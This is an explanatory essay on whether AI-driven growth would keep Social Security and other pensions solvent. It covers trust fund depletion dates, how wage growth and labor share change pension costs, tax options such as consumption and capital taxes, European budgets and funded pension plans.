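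People disagree about how much savers would gain. Trammell and Patel think full automation would probably make inequality grow without end, until the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors control the galaxies. In a 2026 LessWrong thread, one participant wondered whether a holiday in Italy was worth giving up a share of the galaxies. He was replying to a writer who doubted that having another $7,500 in the market would ever matter. It would matter only if inequality were great enough to lock billions of people out, but mild enough that the very richest never found a way to dispossess small investors.

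The same doubt applies to all saving for a world after AGI. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a LessWrong post, describes how revolutionaries took the nobles' property by force, as a hostile AI might. Its writer worries more about owners losing their wealth legally, through laws and financial arrangements too complex for them to follow. If the 35-year-old in the table expects a 10% chance of permanent job loss with no public support, but thinks she would also lose her savings in half of those cases, her best saving rate falls from 43% to 32%.

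## Whether AI would make pensions solvent

A worker who lost both her job and her savings to AI would depend in old age on whatever the government still paid her. In the United States that is mainly Social Security, which is already short of money.

### The shortfall before any boom

*The 2026 Annual Report of the Board of Trustees* (2026) projects that Social Security's retirement fund will run out of reserves in the last quarter of 2032. Its income would then cover 78% of the benefits due under current law. If Congress merged it with the disability fund, which is in good financial health, the combined reserves would last until the third quarter of 2034, and income would then cover 83% of benefits.

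This is called trust fund depletion. Pensions wouldn't stop, because workers would still be paying in, but the program can't spend more than it has. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) describes the result as an automatic 22% cut in the year today's youngest retirees turn 68.

The Trustees put the 75-year gap at 4.42% of taxable payroll (the wages and self-employment earnings that Social Security taxes), or about 1.5% of GDP. To close it immediately, Congress would have to raise the payroll tax from 12.4% to 16.65% or cut everyone's benefits by a quarter. If it waited until 2034, the tax would have to rise to 17.3%. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Social Security Outlook, June 2026* (2026) independently projects a slightly larger gap of 4.65% and depletion dates a few months later.

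AI would have to raise wages very quickly to prevent depletion. In fiscal year 2033, the Trustees expect the combined funds to fall $357 billion short, which is 19% of that year's payroll tax revenue. To close that gap, wages would have to grow about 2.5 percentage points a year faster than projected, starting in 2027, and somewhat faster still to cover the higher benefits of new retirees. Even in the Trustees' optimistic scenario, with more births, more immigration and faster wage growth, the retirement fund lasts only until the summer of 2035. Unless wages start growing much faster almost immediately, Congress will have to act by 2032, even if AI raises wages later.

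### How faster wage growth would help

A new retiree's benefit depends on her past earnings, adjusted for the growth of average wages, so each generation starts with a pension that has kept up with pay. After that, her benefit rises only with prices. So when wages grow quickly, the benefits of people who retired years ago shrink relative to payroll.

A simplified example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose benefits start at 40% of the average wage and last 20 years, and there are 2.7 workers per retiree. If wages grow at a rate *g* after inflation, the cost as a share of payroll is

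(0.40 / 2.7) × the average of 1 / (1 + *g*)^*k* for *k* = 1 to 20

where *k* is the number of years since a person retired. The inputs are close to the real ones. Stanford (2026) puts the average benefit at about 40% of earlier income and life expectancy at 65 at another 20.5 years, and the Trustees count 185 million workers and 71 million beneficiaries. The table also shows the cost with two workers per retiree, since the population is aging.

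| Yearly wage growth after inflation | Cost with 2.7 workers per retiree | Cost with 2 workers per retiree | Benefit after 20 years, as a share of the average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2% | 18% | 25% | 60% |
| 0% | 15% | 20% | 40% |
| 1.14% (the Trustees' assumption) | 13% | 18% | 32% |
| 5% | 9% | 12% | 15% |
| 10% | 6% | 9% | 6% |

The payroll tax is 12.4%, so this simplified program runs a small deficit at the Trustees' growth rate and a comfortable surplus at 5% growth. With only two workers per retiree, it still roughly breaks even at 5%. The real program costs more, at 15.4% of taxable payroll in 2026 and rising to about 20% by the 2080s, partly because more than a sixth of earnings are above the cap and aren't taxed.

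The savings come from pensions falling behind wages. After 20 years of 5% annual growth, a retiree's pension still buys as much as it did at first, but it has fallen from 40% of the average wage to 15%. That hurts retirees who need things whose prices rise with wages, such as a carer's time. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, doubt that voters would accept this. They warn that the budget gains from faster growth may be "at least partly illusory", because Congress may spend them on keeping benefits and services in line with incomes.

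The Trustees test a much narrower range of wage growth, and vary it only from 2035 on:

| Real wage growth, 2035 to 2100 | 75-year balance, % of taxable payroll | Balance in 2100, % of taxable payroll | Combined reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53% | −5.61 | −8.94 | 2034 |
| 1.14% | −4.42 | −6.57 | 2034 |
| 1.74% | −3.27 | −4.55 | 2035 |

Each extra tenth of a percentage point of real wage growth improves the 75-year balance by about 0.19% of payroll. If that relationship held far outside the range in the table, real wage growth of about 3.5% a year would close the gap. That is about three times the growth the Trustees assume, but modest compared with the growth predicted by many people who expect AGI soon.

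*How AI Could Cause Social Security to Run Out of Money Sooner* (O'Brien, 2025) reports a Penn Wharton estimate that larger-than-expected wage gains from AI would close only 4% of Social Security's funding gap. The Penn Wharton researchers expect AI to add less than 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the long run. People who think AGI is near will find that figure far too low, but assuming faster productivity growth isn't enough to show that the gap would close, because higher productivity helps Social Security only if it raises wages.

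### If wages don't share in the growth

Payroll taxes provide about 91% of the retirement fund's income, according to the Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). If output doubled while labor's share of it halved, total pay would not change, and neither would payroll tax revenue.

The Trustees assume that the ratio of compensation to GDP will not change. The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) derives wage growth from productivity growth of 1.63% a year. It subtracts 0.35 percentage points for a difference between two price indexes, 0.09 for the part of pay that goes to benefits such as health insurance, and 0.05 for shorter working hours. That leaves roughly the 1.14% wage growth in the tables.

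AI could well lower that ratio. Pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income. If that share shrank by 1% a year, it would be about 45% after a decade, and the decline would cancel nearly all the wage growth the Trustees expect. By their rule of thumb, the 75-year gap would widen from 4.4% of payroll to more than 6%.

The productivity chapter of the Trustees' assumptions describes an emerging consensus that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, but no consensus on how much it will raise productivity or for how long. Productivity grew 1.2% a year from 2007 to 2019, and according to the chapter, AI could help return growth to the long-run average the Trustees already assume. The forecast therefore partly includes a modest AI boom, and the same boom can't also be counted on to close the gap.

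Social Security could also lose out if wages rose mostly for people who are already well paid, because its payroll tax applies only to the first $184,500 of a worker's earnings in 2026. Dynan and colleagues compare two futures in which AI adds half a percentage point a year to a standard measure of productivity growth. When everyone's income rises in proportion, federal debt after 30 years is lower by 39% of GDP than it would otherwise be. When all the gains go to the top fifth, payroll tax brings in less, but income tax makes up for it and debt is lower by 49% of GDP. The federal budget could therefore improve while Social Security was short of money.

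They also describe a harsher future in which AI leaves 6% fewer people in work and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. In the simplified example, the loss of workers raises Social Security's cost from 13.2% to 14.0% of payroll, with no wage growth to offset it.

Medical progress could add to Social Security's costs by lengthening lives. Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, thinks this may tip AI's overall effect on the program toward a modest loss. But Riedl counts the extra payroll tax from higher wages under another part of the budget, so this view is too pessimistic about the program itself. In the Trustees' projections, the gap widens to 5.20% of payroll if death rates fall by 1.24% a year instead of 0.73%.

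A radical change in lifespan would matter much more, unless wages also grew fast. If retirement in the simplified example lasted 40 years instead of 20, there would be half as many workers per retiree. The cost would rise to 24% of payroll at the Trustees' wage growth but only 13% at 5% growth. At 5% growth, though, the oldest retirees would live on less than 6% of the average wage.

### Taxing something other than wages

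If AI shifts income from workers to owners of capital, governments can tax those owners or tax consumer spending. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) shows that the most a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share approaches 100%. The paper recommends different taxes for different stages of this shift.

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes while people still do most of the consuming. People pay for their spending out of wages or wealth, so a consumption tax reaches both. A constant rate also doesn't penalize those who save now and spend later. Charges on AI use, such as a tax on the tokens (pieces of text) a model processes, could work the same way if they applied only to final customers. Taxes on robots or computing power would discourage investment at this stage.

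Later, AI systems might use much of what they produce, so that it never reaches human consumers. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital directly. They compare this to harvesting, because whatever people take now can't grow into more later. In their simple model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%.

The sums Social Security needs are not enormous. Household spending is about two-thirds of American GDP, so a tax of a little over 2% on all of it would raise 1.5% of GDP. A real tax would exempt some spending, so it would need a higher rate. Retirees would pay it too, although their benefits would rise with any increase in the price index.

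Capital taxes are harder to collect. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys proposals to tax capital income, wealth, robots, AI chips and tokens, and warns that many capital taxes would need international cooperation because capital can move abroad easily.

Another option is to give the public a stake in AI firms. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz to do this through "equity taxes". Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take half of the largest ones. Riedl objects that shares bring in no cash until the companies pay dividends or the government sells. Shares therefore can't cover the 2032 shortfall, but the delay matters less for a gap that keeps growing into the 2080s.

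Congress would also have to authorize moving the money to Social Security, since general tax revenue doesn't go there automatically. It already does this for the part of Medicare that covers doctors and prescription drugs. The federal government provides about three-quarters of that fund's income and adjusts its contribution every year to match costs, so the fund can't run out.

### Whether abundance makes reform unnecessary

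No prominent economist or politician seems to have argued outright that AI makes pension reform unnecessary. The nearest claims are about the federal budget as a whole. Riedl quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as saying that "the budget may balance without us doing anything" because growth will be so high. Elon Musk has called AI and robotics "the only thing that can solve for the debt situation". His retirement advice was about people's own savings.

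Riedl calculates that balancing the budget would take a permanent rise in productivity growth from 1.5% to about 5.5% a year. A one-point rise, similar to the internet boom, would bring in $834 billion in 2036, when the deficit will be about $4.4 trillion under current policies. Higher interest rates and help for displaced workers would offset part of that gain. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. 'Grow' Its Way Out of Debt?* said the economy would have to grow about 4% a year, twice its current rate, just to hold debt steady relative to GDP. That figure assumes a deficit of 2.6% of GDP before interest and a real interest rate of 1.4%.

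AGI might well produce growth far above 5.5%. But Riedl adds that the scenario most likely to balance the budget is also most likely to bring demands for a universal basic income, which could cost more than $1 trillion a year.

A better argument for optimism doesn't depend on wages rising. Social Security will cost 5.3% of GDP in 2026 and take in 4.4%, not counting interest. If output doubled while wages stood still, both figures would halve, and the gap would shrink from 0.9% of GDP to about 0.45%. The Trustees' projected gap for 2100 would fall from 2.2% to 1.1%. The trust fund would be just as insolvent as before, but the country could cover the shortfall with half as large a share of its income.

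Whether AI would make pensions solvent is a political question. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues that Social Security's future depends less on a shock such as AI than on how well leaders manage it. Past growth is not very encouraging. Dynan and colleagues note that median personal income is more than 50% higher in real terms than half a century ago, yet there is still little public support for higher taxes or lower benefits.

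### Europe's version of the problem

European governments also tax labor more heavily than capital, and they pay for more services out of taxes. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models how automation would affect the budgets of the 27 EU countries. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12%, but deficits grow by almost 1% of output, mostly because income shifts from labor to capital. Deficits in Slovakia and Greece grow over three times as much as those in Luxembourg and the Netherlands.

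The result assumes that public services such as health care grow with demand, and that cash benefits keep pace with the economy. If governments tie those benefits to prices or wages, spending on them falls as a share of output by more than the deficit rises. Linking pensions to prices can therefore offset the deficit increase in a European budget, much as it helps Social Security, again because pensioners' incomes grow more slowly than the economy. Countries whose automation depends on foreign investors do worse, because some of the income goes abroad and isn't taxed at home.

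### Pension funds that own assets

Social Security holds its reserves entirely in special US government bonds, so a boom in AI shares would not increase them. Funded pensions usually own shares, and a large enough boom could make an underfunded plan solvent even if wages stagnated. But these pensions are also exposed to falls like that of 2022, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index lost about a third of its value.

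Fast growth would probably raise interest rates, which would make promised pensions cheaper to fund because money set aside today would earn more before the pensions are due. Suppose a plan's promises fall due in 15 years on average and are worth $100 million today at 4% interest. The plan holds $80 million, half in shares and half in bonds of similar length, so it is 80% funded. If rates rise to 5%, the value of its promises falls to $87 million and the value of its bonds falls from $40 million to $35 million.

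| What happens to the plan's shares as rates rise to 5% | Assets as a share of promises |
|---|---|
| They fall by a third | 71% |
| They don't change | 86% |
| They rise 50% | 109% |

Higher rates help this plan because its promises are larger than its bond holdings. A plan that had matched its promises with bonds would gain almost nothing, and one that links pensions to final salaries would owe more if wages rose sharply. An employer whose business AI has ruined may be unable to cover a shortfall. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal insurer that covers most private American plans, then pays the pensions up to a legal limit.
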